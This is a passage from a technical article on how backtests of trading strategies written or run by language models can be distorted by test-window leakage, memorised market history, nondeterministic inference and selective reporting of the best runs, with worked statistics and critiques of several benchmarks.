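It is also unclear which data the returns cover. Cao and colleagues state that all their results use the 2025 test period, but also that the current evaluation uses ten-bar samples from that period, with no trading costs, and that they have left full-year backtests for later. Ten bars are too few to compute a 20-bar average or to complete 12 trades, since a purchase and its sale must fall on different bars. The returns must therefore come from a longer window or from several tests combined. The paper does not specify the asset or whether the bars were daily or one-minute. It also gives no buy-and-hold return, so for a strategy that can only hold an asset or stay in cash, 22.2% could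 be excellent or worse than holding the asset throughout.

These gaps make it impossible to tell how much the feedback inflated the return, but the procedure alone rules out the 22.2% as a test result. A test window is useful because nothing in the strategy depends on it. Once a result from the window goes into a prompt, the next version of the strategy depends on that window, which has become part of the design data even if the program itself never reads a future price.

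Repeated revision can inflate a score faster than choosing among finished programs. Suppose a model can add ten optional filters to a strategy, none of which has any real value. In the test window each filter changes the return by a random amount $X$, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 2 percentage points. If the model tries the filters one by one and keeps those that help, each adds on average

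$$E[\max(0, X)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma,$$

or 0.8 points, which makes 8 points for all ten. Now suppose the model instead writes ten complete programs without feedback, a coin toss decides whether each program includes each filter, and someone picks the best. The expected gain is then only about 5 points. On new data both gains disappear.

A person can cause the same leak without an automated loop. If a trader sees a loss in the test window's profit curve and asks the model for a filter to avoid it, the trader has used the test data to design the strategy.

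The simplest protection is to show the search only results from the design window, as Gençay's system does. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), a later paper by the same author, points to statistical methods for cases where some feedback is necessary. One, the reusable holdout, limits what each answer reveals, so that a test set stays valid through many rounds of questions. Another, the Ladder, was designed for competition leaderboards and releases a new score, rounded, only when it improves on the best so far. Under a rule like that, the models in SysTradeBench would have learned much less from each round.

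### What the model remembers about the test period

Suppose a trader asks a model with a 2025 training cutoff for a strategy on technology shares, to be tested on 2020 to 2024. The model might pick Nvidia, hold it through short falls, and move to cash when market volatility passes a level that singles out March 2020. Each choice is easy to justify, and the program may process its bars in chronological order. A sandbox without a network connection would not prevent the leak, because the information reached the model during training. Changing the later prices in the data would not expose it either, since the constants in the code would stay the same.

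A model gives clear evidence of such memory when it mentions later events that nobody could have foreseen. In an experiment described in the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a language model read company earnings calls from 2019 and named COVID-19 as a risk.

*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how look-ahead bias affects trading profits. Glasserman and Lin asked GPT-3.5 whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price, then bought the shares with good news and sold short those with bad news. They repeated the test with the company's name and main products replaced by "Blahblahblah", which should have lowered the profit if the model remembered what had happened next. Contrary to their expectation, the replacement raised the average daily return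 within the training period, from 25.08 to 30.97 basis points on one set of headlines (borderline statistically significant) and from 10.74 to 13.84 on another (statistically significant).

Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a distraction effect, in which general knowledge of a company interferes with the model's reading of a headline. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan, GPT-3.5 judged the news bad for Allergan's shares, perhaps because the deal later collapsed. With the name hidden, it judged the news good, and the shares rose 6% in the next trading period. Hiding names removes both helpful memory and harmful distraction. The change in profit shows only the net effect, so it does not rule out that GPT-3.5 remembered the outcomes.

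rta-bench-1 tests separately whether models remember a period and whether knowing the names changes their trading. With no market data at all, GPT-5.6 Luna had to say how individual shares moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (1 would be a perfect ordering), and it got the direction right 75% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. For windows after its training cutoff the correlation fell to 0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.52 for 2022, while the small Llama 3.2 3B managed only 0.06.

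The benchmark also runs each trading period twice, once with real names and dates and once blind. The blind version replaces company names with codes and dates with day numbers, and sets every share's first price to 100. Over 43 pairs of runs, the named version returned 1.3 percentage points more on average, which is small compared with the 5.2-point average difference between runs that differed only in their seed. The named portfolios also moved about 0.21 percentage points more for each 1% move in the market, and they were more sensitive to the market in 38 of the 43 pairs. With real names, the agents mainly took on more market exposure and showed no sign of choosing better shares. GPT-5.6 Luna also did not make better 20-day forecasts when it had the names. The model remembered 2022 well but apparently made little use of that memory in these tasks.

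Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, looked for a link between recall and forecasting. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asked whether the share had gone up or down that day, allowing the answers "up", "down" and "unknown". Their measure, Lookahead Propensity or $L$, is the total probability the model assigns to "up" and "down". For 29 July 2020, when Kodak's shares soared after news of a government loan, the probability of "up" alone was 0.9999. About 23% of the cases within the training period had an $L$ of at least 0.95. In 2024, after the model's cutoff, none of 7,806 cases had an $L$ above 0.0001.

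They then used the model to classify 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (1), neutral (0) or bad (−1), and tested whether this signal, $S$, predicted the next day's return better when $L$ was high. Leaving out terms for the company, the date and $L$ itself, the estimated relation was

$$\text{next-day return} = (0.141 + 0.162\,L)\,S,$$

in percentage points. A good headline was thus worth 0.14 points where the model had no recall and 0.30 where it had full recall. The extra term had a *t*-statistic of 3.64. An increase of one standard deviation in $L$ raised the signal's value by about 32% of its average. In a second test, on forecasts of company investment, the corresponding figure was about 12%.

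The extra term may have another explanation. A model remembers best the days that got the most press coverage, and prices probably moved more on those days, so a correct reading of the headline would have earned more even without memory. Gao and colleagues found that the extra term was no longer significant after the cutoff (*t* = 1.06), but $L$ is almost exactly zero throughout that period, which leaves hardly any variation to test. Their more direct evidence is that the direction the model recalled without a headline predicted returns before the cutoff (*t* = 3.53) but not after it.

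The signal's value also did not come mainly from memory. After the cutoff, a one-step change in the headline signal still predicted a 0.44-point difference in return, about twice the average before the cutoff.

Other studies compare trading results before and after the cutoff. *Profit Mirage* (2025) reports that the Sharpe ratios of five trading agents built on GPT-4o fell by 51% to 62%, and their returns by 50% to 72%, once the test moved past the model's cutoff. Memory may explain part of such a drop, but developers may also have tuned the agents to the earlier period, and the market may have changed.

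*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) tried to hold market conditions constant by choosing two six-month periods in which five large technology shares rose by about the same amount, 25.3% in 2021 and 24.8% in 2024. The comparison includes three commercial "Pitinf" models whose training data stops in January 2020, before both periods, and simple rules that use no language model. The table gives each one's return minus the return from buying and holding the five shares, in percentage points.

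| Model or rule | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.4 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
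| Moving-average rule | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |

The standard models lost much of their advantage and the Pitinf models did not, as one would expect if memory had helped in 2021. However, the last three rows involve no model memory, and their figures still changed by about 10 points. The agents set their portfolios once a month, so each figure depends on six decisions about five shares. Benhenda calls the work a proof of concept, and the results are too noisy to estimate the size of the bias.

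Li and colleagues tried to remove the memory instead. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model twice for every word of its answer. One run receives the market data, and the other receives only the share, the date and an instruction to recall what happened. If $z_{\text{data}}$ and $z_{\text{memory}}$ are the scores that the two runs assign to each possible next word, the model chooses its word from

$$z = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{data}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{memory}}.$$

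The strength α is high when the model is unusually confident about that share on that date and falls to zero when it is no more confident than usual.

When Qwen2.5-14B traded the five technology shares from 2010 to 2020, FinCAD lowered its final balance by 45% on average. On Nvidia, FinCAD lowered the balance from $1,089,000 to $237,000. The average reduction was 19% for Phi-4-14B and 67% for the most affected of the five models. In 2025, after the models' cutoffs, FinCAD left Phi-4's results on these shares unchanged and raised Qwen's slightly.

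Those reductions don't measure how much profit came from memory. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for that proportion, and they ran each test with a single seed, on models of only 7 to 14 billion parameters. The stocks had risen so much that any method that made a model hold less of them would have cut its profit. Even with their memories intact, Phi-4 and Qwen did worse than buying and holding in eight of their ten tests, whereas a model that could make full use of its memory should have done far better.

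A comparison of model rankings gives FinCAD somewhat better support. Li and colleagues ranked eleven models by Sharpe ratio on an S&P 500 fund, in 2010–2020 and again in 2025. The average rank correlation between the two periods was 0.779 without correction and 0.846 with FinCAD. Hiding names lowered it to 0.547, and a stronger instruction not to use future knowledge lowered it to 0.482. Eleven models and one later year are too few to settle the matter, but the figures don't support the idea that a warning in the prompt solves the problem.

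### What carries over to models that write code

All these measurements come from models that make forecasts or trades themselves, and such a model can draw on its memory of a particular date at every decision. A program cannot query the model once it is running, so any information the model has memorised must be in the code from the start, as a list of shares, a choice of rule or a parameter. The 32% from Gao and colleagues and the reductions under FinCAD therefore do not transfer to generated code. The finding that models retain a good deal of information about how individual shares performed before their cutoff does carry over.

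In principle, a few parameter choices could carry a lot of information. A strategy with five parameters and ten sensible values for each has 100,000 variants. If none had any skill and their results were independent, the best would have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.0 over five years by luck alone (4.4 standard errors of 0.45 each). If a model's training had somehow encoded which variant this was, the model could write it in a single attempt, and the harness would record one trial. Real variants closely resemble each other, so 2.0 is an upper limit. Training text also seldom reports how a 17-day average performed against a 20-day one.

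The choice of assets is a more likely route for leakage, because training text reports which companies did well. A model asked for a portfolio of leading technology companies will probably name those that are leading now. This would reproduce survivorship bias even when the price files are complete. rta-bench-1's list of today's large companies beat the index fund by 23 points in 2020.

A harness is therefore more exposed to leakage from the model's memory when it leaves more choices to the model. SysTradeBench fixes the rules, parameters and assets in advance, so memory has little opportunity to influence the strategy. A request for a profitable strategy with no further details leaves all three choices to the model.

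Gencay's experiments come closest to testing the intermediate case. The models chose rules and parameters from a menu, but the system chose the shares. The test windows lasted four and nine years, so they must have overlapped with the models' training data. Still, no strategy the models discovered passed the evaluation, so whatever they remembered did not give them a detectable edge when they could not choose the shares.

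A more direct experiment would give a model the same request twice, once with real names and dates and once with disguised ones, and compare the programs it writes. None of these studies did this with generated code, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Disguising the request would not remove the trader's own hindsight, since the person who writes it usually knows which shares and kinds of strategy did well.

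## Why the same test gives different results

A harness can give different scores on repeated runs even after every leak is closed. The model may write a different program from the same prompt, the program may behave differently each time it runs, or the computer, libraries or price files may have changed since the last run. Each cause needs its own test, because rerunning one program does not show what the model would have written on another attempt.

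### Why a model changes its answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it calculates a score $z_i$ for every token it knows, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model has just written `close` and only `<` and `<=` are plausible next, with scores of 20.1 and 20.0. It writes `<` 52% of the time at temperature 1 and 54% of the time at 0.7. The software chooses between them with a random draw, which a seed can make repeatable. At temperature 0 it makes no draw, so `<` should appear every time because it has the higher score.

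A language model may give different outputs for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI lab Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. In Python, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the exact answer is zero.

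Results vary because the server processes users' requests together in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The order of addition therefore depends on how busy the service is. In one demonstration, the lab computed the first row of a matrix product alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. The two versions differed by up to 1,669, in sums of 4,096 products as large as a million. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip, every result was identical to the last bit, although many people blame the chip for the variation because it adds numbers on many cores at once and may finish them in any order.

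Such differences change the text only when two tokens are almost tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains. Near-ties are easy to produce. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in this kind of computing, neighbouring numbers near 20 are 0.125 apart, and the scores of `<` and `<=` above differ by less than that. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities varied on several types of chip and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice of token is least certain.

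One changed token can alter everything after it, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found this effect especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Batch size, GPU count and GPU version all affected the responses.

It is harder to say how often this happens. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through the small model Qwen3-8B in five batch arrangements at temperature 0. Four outputs matched and the fifth differed from the 58th token onwards, which shows that the effect is real but doesn't give a rate. A forum summary of the Thinking Machines post, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, and a single answer after the lab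 made the arithmetic independent of batch size.

Sending requests one at a time doesn't fully solve the problem. Servers often store and reuse the computation for the start of a prompt, which changes how many tokens they process in one pass. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this alone can change an answer. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. Setting a seed doesn't help, because it controls the random draw and not the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

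### How much the results vary

Programs with different text can still make the same trades. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of the code in each experiment at temperature 0. All were correct and differed only in details such as variable names, comments and layout. A description of a trading strategy leaves more room for differences that affect trades, since it may not specify the length of a moving average or the size of a stop-loss.

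In AlphaForgeBench, Zhang and colleagues had models write trading programs from descriptions at three levels of detail, with five programs per description at temperature 0 and five at 0.7. When the description gave every rule, no model's average Sharpe ratio differed by more than 0.002 between the two temperatures. The largest difference was 0.028 when the description left out parameters and 0.029 when it gave only a goal. The paper's claim that the difference is always below 0.008 is true only for averages over all three levels.

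Even 0.029 is small, but each of these averages covers about 450 programs, so it would stay steady even if individual programs varied widely. The variation among the five programs written from one description is more informative, and it was about a tenth of the variation between descriptions. Sharpe ratios varied around each model's average with a standard deviation of about 0.27. If most of that came from differences between descriptions, rewriting the code would typically change the Sharpe ratio by about 0.03. That is far below 0.45, the standard error of a five-year Sharpe ratio due to luck alone. The typical variation could be this small even if, for an occasional description, one program in five did something quite different.

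Models that choose each trade themselves are much less stable. Zhang and colleagues gave six models daily Bitcoin prices and indicators for 2025 and asked them each day to buy with all available money, hold, or sell everything. Each model traded through the year five times at each temperature, without trading costs. The table shows approximate returns for five of the models.

| Model | Days on which the five runs disagreed, temperature 0 | Same, temperature 0.7 | Range of returns, temperature 0 |
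|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.9% | 40.3% | −20% to +5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.7% | 85.9% | −40% to +10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.8% | 69.0% | −30% to +10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 88.4% | 77.6% | −40% to −10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.7% | – | −50% to about 0% |

The disagreement rates overstate the problem somewhat, because "buy" and "hold" have the same effect when the model is already fully invested, but the wide ranges of returns show that many of the differences did matter. Some of the paper's figures also contradict each other. The paper gives DeepSeek's best return as 10% in one place and 40% in another. It also reports that pairs of Grok runs agreed on 75.7% of days on average, which is impossible if the five runs disagreed on 88.4% of days. On a day with any disagreement, at most four runs can match, so at most six of the ten pairs agree, and the average cannot exceed 65%.

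The agents in rta-bench-1 decide only once every five trading days, but their results vary too. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, 54 pairs of runs, each with the same model and period but different seeds, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If the returns follow a normal distribution, a single run has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The average returns of the best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so ranking two models by one run of each could easily put them in the wrong order.

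Most of the variation must come from the model's replies. The seed in this benchmark controls only the codes that replace company names in blind runs. It probably contributes little to the 5.2-point gap, because repeating a run with the same seed produced an average gap of 5.4 points over 24 pairs, though small changes to the benchmark's code between some of those runs may explain part of that. The engine did not cause the variation, since it reproduced every fill in all 91 runs when given the model's recorded replies.

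### Replaying the model's answers

Recorded replies also let researchers measure the effect of the engine separately. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, tested how much return trading agents lose under less favourable execution. One engine filled orders immediately and in full. The other delayed each order by one step, limited it to 5% of the trading volume and charged more for price movement. Five models traded in three artificial markets for 24 days under each engine, which gave 450 pairs of runs.

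The two runs in each pair usually contained different decisions. Only 89 pairs (19.8%) had the same decisions throughout, and all 89 came from a model that hardly ever traded. None of the 360 pairs from the four active models matched. Of the pairs that diverged, 61% already differed in the first response, before the engine had filled any orders.

Xue therefore saved each sequence of responses as a "tape" and played every tape through both engines. The difference between the original runs then splits into two parts, in percentage points of return:

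$$\underbrace{-1.35}_{\text{original runs}} = \underbrace{-1.70}_{\text{engine}} + \underbrace{0.35}_{\text{responses}}$$

The engine's effect has a 95% interval from −2.30 to −1.17. The responses' effect has an interval from −0.61 to 1.36, so it could be zero. Comparing the original runs would have understated the drop caused by the harsher engine by about a fifth. The responses mattered more for the Sharpe ratio, which was 0.81 higher on average for tapes recorded under the harsher engine, with an interval that excludes zero.

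A tape repeats the same decisions even when worse fills leave the agent with a different portfolio. The experiment therefore misses any adjustment the model would have made. All the artificial prices also ended higher than they started, so the 1.70 points may not apply in a falling market.

A saved program serves the same purpose as a tape without that drawback, because it can react to its own fills without querying a model again. This works only if the program does the same thing every time it runs.

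### Randomness inside the program

Each of these lines can make a program's result depend on something other than the prices and the rules.

```python
if random.random() < 0.5: buy()                             # random number
recent = prices[pd.Timestamp.now() - pd.Timedelta("60D"):]  # clock
class Strategy: seen = []                                   # leftover state
pick = list({"AAPL", "MSFT", "TSLA"})[0]                    # unordered collection
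```

The first line randomly skips about half of the purchases, so each run skips different ones unless the random seed is fixed. The second selects the 60 days before the program runs, so a backtest started in May uses different prices from one started in March.

The list in the third line belongs to the class, so if a harness runs the strategy twice in one Python process, the second run starts with whatever the first one added. The last line might break a tie between three equally good shares. Python sets have no guaranteed order, and by default Python arranges sets of text differently each time it starts, so the program may buy Apple the first time it is started and Tesla the next. Cao and colleagues also warn about joining price tables without sorting the result.

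### Changes outside the program

A program with none of these faults can still give a different result in a new environment. In pandas versions older than 3.0, `pct_change()` fills in a missing price and then calculates the return, whereas version 3.0 leaves the gap. If day 3 were missing from the six-price example, an older version would show a return of 0 for day 3 and 1.96% for day 4, while version 3.0 would show no return for either day. Numerical libraries may also divide a sum among several processor threads, so the order of addition may change with the number of threads.

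Newly downloaded price files can cause larger changes. Providers often lower all earlier prices after a dividend or a share split. If a $100 share pays a $1 dividend, they multiply its earlier prices by 0.99. A past close of $100.50 then becomes $99.50, so a rule to buy below $100 triggers a purchase that it did not trigger before.

### How a rounding error becomes a trade

Rounding errors usually have no visible effect on a backtest unless a value falls exactly on a threshold. This could happen in a strategy that adds three indicator scores and buys for the next day if the total is above 0.6, when the scores add up to exactly 0.6.

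```python
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 > 0.6   # True: the total is 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) > 0.6   # False: the total is 0.6
```

If these are the scores on day 3 of the six-price example, the first version buys at 101 and gains 3.0% when the price closes at 104 the next day, while the second stays in cash. A difference of about 10⁻¹⁶ in the totals therefore changes the return by three percentage points. The extra trade may also affect later ones, for instance by using up cash or triggering a waiting period.

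A tiny change in a price can alter a trading decision when the price exactly equals its threshold. Such ties are common because prices move in whole cents and programmers like round numbers. If the gap between price and threshold were instead equally likely to be anything from −2% to +2% of the price, a change of one part in 10¹⁶ would alter only about one decision in 400 trillion, so it would never matter in practice.

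Changes in the data are larger and can alter a decision even without a tie. If a provider rounds an adjusted price of $100 to the nearest cent, the error can reach half a cent, or 0.005%. Under the same assumption, an error of that size alters one decision in 800, which amounts to one or two over five years of daily trading.

### The three-seed check in SysTradeBench

SysTradeBench's non-determinism gate runs a program with three different seeds and records the entry time, exit time, direction and profit of each completed trade. It then hashes each run's list of trades with SHA-256, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the list changes. The program passes if all three hashes match.

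Cao and colleagues also say that profits, account values and prices need not match exactly. They allow a difference of

$$|x_1-x_2| < 10^{-6}\,\max(|x_1|,|x_2|,1),$$

which is 10 cents on an account of $100,000. But their formula for the hash includes the profit without rounding it, and a hash can't allow for small differences. Suppose a trade makes 10, 20 and 30 cents on three parts of a position. Depending on the order of addition, the total is $0.6 or $0.6000000000000001. The difference is about nine billion times smaller than the tolerance allows, yet the hashes don't match and the program fails.

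Rounding the profits to the nearest cent first would prevent most of these failures, but not all. Profits of $1.0049999 and $1.0050001 differ by much less than the tolerance, but one rounds to $1.00 and the other to $1.01. Checking the difference between the two unrounded profits against the tolerance avoids the problem. The fault probably matters little in practice, because a program that runs three times on one computer usually adds the numbers in the same order each time.

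The seeds are a more serious weakness, because a program can override them. The harness sets a seed just before it starts the strategy, but under the benchmark's rules, a program that uses NumPy's random numbers should call `np.random.seed()` at the start of its `run()` function. That call replaces the harness's seed. If it has no argument, NumPy takes a new, unpredictable seed from the operating system, whereas a fixed number makes all three runs use the same random numbers.

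Suppose the strategy in the six-price example follows the original rule of holding the share for a day after a rise, but acts on a signal only if `np.random.rand()` returns less than 0.5. The table gives the random numbers for the two signals that matter, from days 2 and 4.

| Seed | Random numbers | Days holding the share | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55, 0.72 | none | 0% |
| 2 | 0.44, 0.03 | 3 and 5 | −1.9% |
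| 42 | 0.37, 0.95 | 3 | −0.98% |
| 123 | 0.70, 0.29 | 5 | −0.96% |

If the program doesn't set its own seed, the harness gets different trades with seeds 42 and 123 and correctly rejects the program. If the programmer adds `np.random.seed(42)` as the first line of `run()`, every run holds the share on day 3 only, and the program passes. Its result still depends on an arbitrary number, since changing 42 to 0 would remove the trade. The gate doesn't stop a programmer from choosing the seed with the best result.

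The benchmark's scoring even encourages the extra line, because a program that passes the gates but uses NumPy's random numbers loses two of the ten points for determinism unless it sets a seed. The gate also fails a strategy if different seeds lead to different trades, even if it always gives the same result for the same seed and is therefore fully repeatable.

Other causes can go undetected because the three runs are too similar. A program that reads the date will normally get the same date each time if the runs are within minutes of each other. Reading the clock with `datetime.now()` lowers the determinism score by two points but does not fail the gate. If the runs share a Python process, sets of strings will probably keep the same order.

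The hash also covers only completed trades, so a strategy that buys on a random day and never sells would produce an empty list on every run and pass. The gate rejected only one program that had run without errors, but given these gaps, that is weak evidence that the rest were deterministic.

Cao and colleagues fix the library versions and use stored price files, with checksums to detect changes. This is sensible for comparing models because every program runs under the same conditions, but the gate cannot show whether a result would still hold after a pandas update or a new download of the same prices.

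### What a better test would change

A better test would start by running the saved program twice in new processes with the same seed, data, libraries and date. Any difference between the two results is a fault. The test would then change one condition at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| The model's writing | Generate several programs from one prompt | Prompt, model settings, data, engine, seed |
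| Random numbers | The seed, with the program's own seed-setting disabled | Program, data, libraries, date |
| The clock | The date the computer reports | Program, data, libraries, seed |
| Leftover state | Run twice in one process, then in a new process | Program, data, libraries, seed, date |
| Unordered collections | Python's setting for the order of sets, and the order of the shares in the data | Program, prices, libraries, seed |
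| Libraries and threads | Library versions, then the number of threads | Program, data, seed, date |
| Price data | Use copies of the same period downloaded on different dates | Program, libraries, seed |

Disabling the program's seed-setting has to include NumPy's newer random generators. A program that calls `np.random.default_rng(42)` ignores the harness's seed completely.

The comparison should require the same trade times, directions and quantities, and allow a small tolerance only for amounts of money. It should also cover the position and account value at every bar, so that it catches differences in holdings that have not been sold. When a strategy uses random numbers on purpose, the harness should report its results over many seeds instead of failing it. For the strategy in the table of seeds, it would report a range from 0% to −1.9%.

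Generating five programs from one prompt and running each with five seeds takes 25 backtests and separates two of the causes. If each program gives the same result with every seed but the programs' results differ, the variation comes from differences in the code the model wrote. If a single program's results vary with the seed, randomness within the program contributes. Agents that trade directly need recorded model replies instead, as in Xue's experiment.

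Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove the effect of the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for this in the serving software SGLang. Users of a commercial service normally cannot control which requests share their batch, so they cannot count on getting the same program again and need to save the one they tested.

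## How variation between runs becomes an inflated score

Saving a program makes its result repeatable but doesn't record why someone chose that program. If it was the highest-scoring of ten, its score is probably too high, even if all ten backtests were correct.

### Keeping some runs and dropping others

The simplest form of selection is to run a strategy several times and report the best result. Choosing a seed that gives a good result has the same effect but is harder to notice. The strategy in the previous section that acted on its signals at random returned between −1.9% and 0%, depending on the seed, and about −1% on average. A developer who fixes the seed at 0 can report that the strategy breaks even, and anyone who reruns it with that seed will get the same result.

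Retrying until a run passes a check is another form of selection, because passes due to luck still count. Suppose a program takes its seed from the operating system and produces one of two trade lists with equal probability. It would pass SysTradeBench's three-run check, which requires all three lists to match, a quarter of the time. A developer allowed ten attempts would have a 94% chance of passing at least once. If the check is a profit target, retrying inflates the score directly. A strategy with no skill has a 16% chance of a Sharpe ratio above 1 in a one-year test. With ten independent strategies of this kind, the chance that at least one exceeds 1 is 82%.

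Dropping crashed runs because they have no score can inflate the average, since crashes can have the same cause as losses. Suppose five programs written from one prompt differ in how much they borrow. Three return 12%, 5% and −3%. The other two each lose 40% and then stop with an error because their cash has run out. The three surviving runs average 4.7%, while all five average −13.2%.

### What harnesses do with failures

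SysTradeBench excludes any program that fails a validity gate from its quality scores. Only 61.8% of submissions passed every gate, and the failures were concentrated in the harder strategies. The simplest strategy, a moving-average crossover, averaged 7.85 out of 10 for quality, and the hardest averaged 5.00. A model whose programs were of exactly average quality for each strategy would therefore score 7.85 if only its crossover program passed, but 6.4 if its programs passed on all 12 strategies. Cao and colleagues also publish the pass rates, which show that DeepSeek-R1, for example, passed on only one strategy.

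MARKET-BENCH includes failures in the average. It gives each model up to three attempts at a task, and if none of the programs runs, it assigns the error of a backtest that repeats its starting values throughout. This avoids rewarding a model for skipping hard tasks, but a program that runs and gives wrong answers can get a larger error than one that crashes. On the benchmark's second strategy, which trades Coca-Cola shares against Pepsi shares, Amazon's Nova Premier never produced a program that ran. Its assigned error of 133.10 put it fourth of 13 models, ahead of GPT-5.1 Codex-Max, whose programs ran in all five rounds with an average error of 136.97.

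Srivastava and colleagues define a round's error as the lowest among its successful attempts, but retries probably inflate the accuracy figures less than this rule suggests. There were only 329 attempts over 195 combinations of model and round, and in 53 of those combinations no program ran. If each of these 53 used all three attempts, the other 142 used about 1.2 each, so the harness seems to have stopped at the first program that ran. Quoting a model's best round would be much more misleading. On the simplest strategy, GPT-5.1 Codex-Max had an error of 0.002 in its best round and 845 on average, although the rounds used different data and some may have been harder than others.

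A third approach is to record everything. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes trading rules and fixed code tests them. The system logs every proposal, refusal, crash and result, and each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so nobody can secretly delete a bad run. It opens the final test window only once for each candidate rule, even if the run then crashes.

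### The expected best of N

The size of the inflation depends on how many trials there were and how much their scores varied. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for independent trials whose scores follow a normal distribution. If the strategies have no skill and their scores have a standard deviation of σ, the best of $N$ will on average score

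$$\sigma K(N), \qquad K(N) = (1-c)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + c\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right).$$

The constant $c$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and $e$ is about 2.718. A standard normal variable stays below $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ with probability $q$. The first term uses the level that one draw in $N$ exceeds on average, and the second uses a higher level because the best draw sometimes lands far above the first level.

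For ten trials the two levels are 1.282 and 1.789, so

$$K(10) = 0.423 \times 1.282 + 0.577 \times 1.789 = 1.57.$$

The exact answer is 1.54, so the approximation is good even for small $N$.

The inflation also depends on σ, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio. If daily returns have standard deviation $s$, their average over a year has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{252}$. The annualized Sharpe ratio divides the average daily return by $s$ and multiplies it by $\sqrt{252}$, so its standard error is about 1. The best of ten independent strategies with a true Sharpe ratio of zero will therefore show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6 over one year, on average. Over five years, the standard error falls to 0.45 and the best of ten shows about 0.7.

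| Trials | Best score, one-year test (σ = 1) | Best score, five-year test (σ = 0.45) | Best score, similar programs (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Bailey and colleagues use the same formula to limit how many versions a researcher should try. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent versions should expect the best to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1 even if none has any skill. The table also shows that the first few trials inflate the best score most. In a one-year test, going from one trial to ten raises the expected best Sharpe ratio by 1.6, while going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.7.

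The last column applies to repeated runs of similar code. Ten programs written from the same description mostly hold the same shares on the same days, so a lucky year raises all ten scores. Picking the best one adds only what comes from differences between the programs. If each one-year Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1 and each pair of programs has a correlation of 0.91, the scores differ from one another with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.91}$, or 0.3, and picking the best of ten adds about 0.5. The score still includes the shared luck, which is the larger error.

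This is why the spread should be measured from the runs themselves. In AlphaForgeBench, rewriting a program from the same description probably changed the Sharpe ratio by about 0.03, so keeping the best of ten versions would add only about 0.05 to the ratio. Picking the best run inflates the score far more for agents that choose each trade themselves. In rta-bench-1, single runs had a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points of return, so the best of five would beat the average by more than 5 points.

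### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the expected maximum into a test. The calculation starts with the number of trials $N$ and the variance $V$ of their Sharpe ratios, which give a luck threshold:

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\,K(N).$$

It then measures how far the chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio lies above the threshold, in units of that ratio's own error, and converts the distance to a probability:

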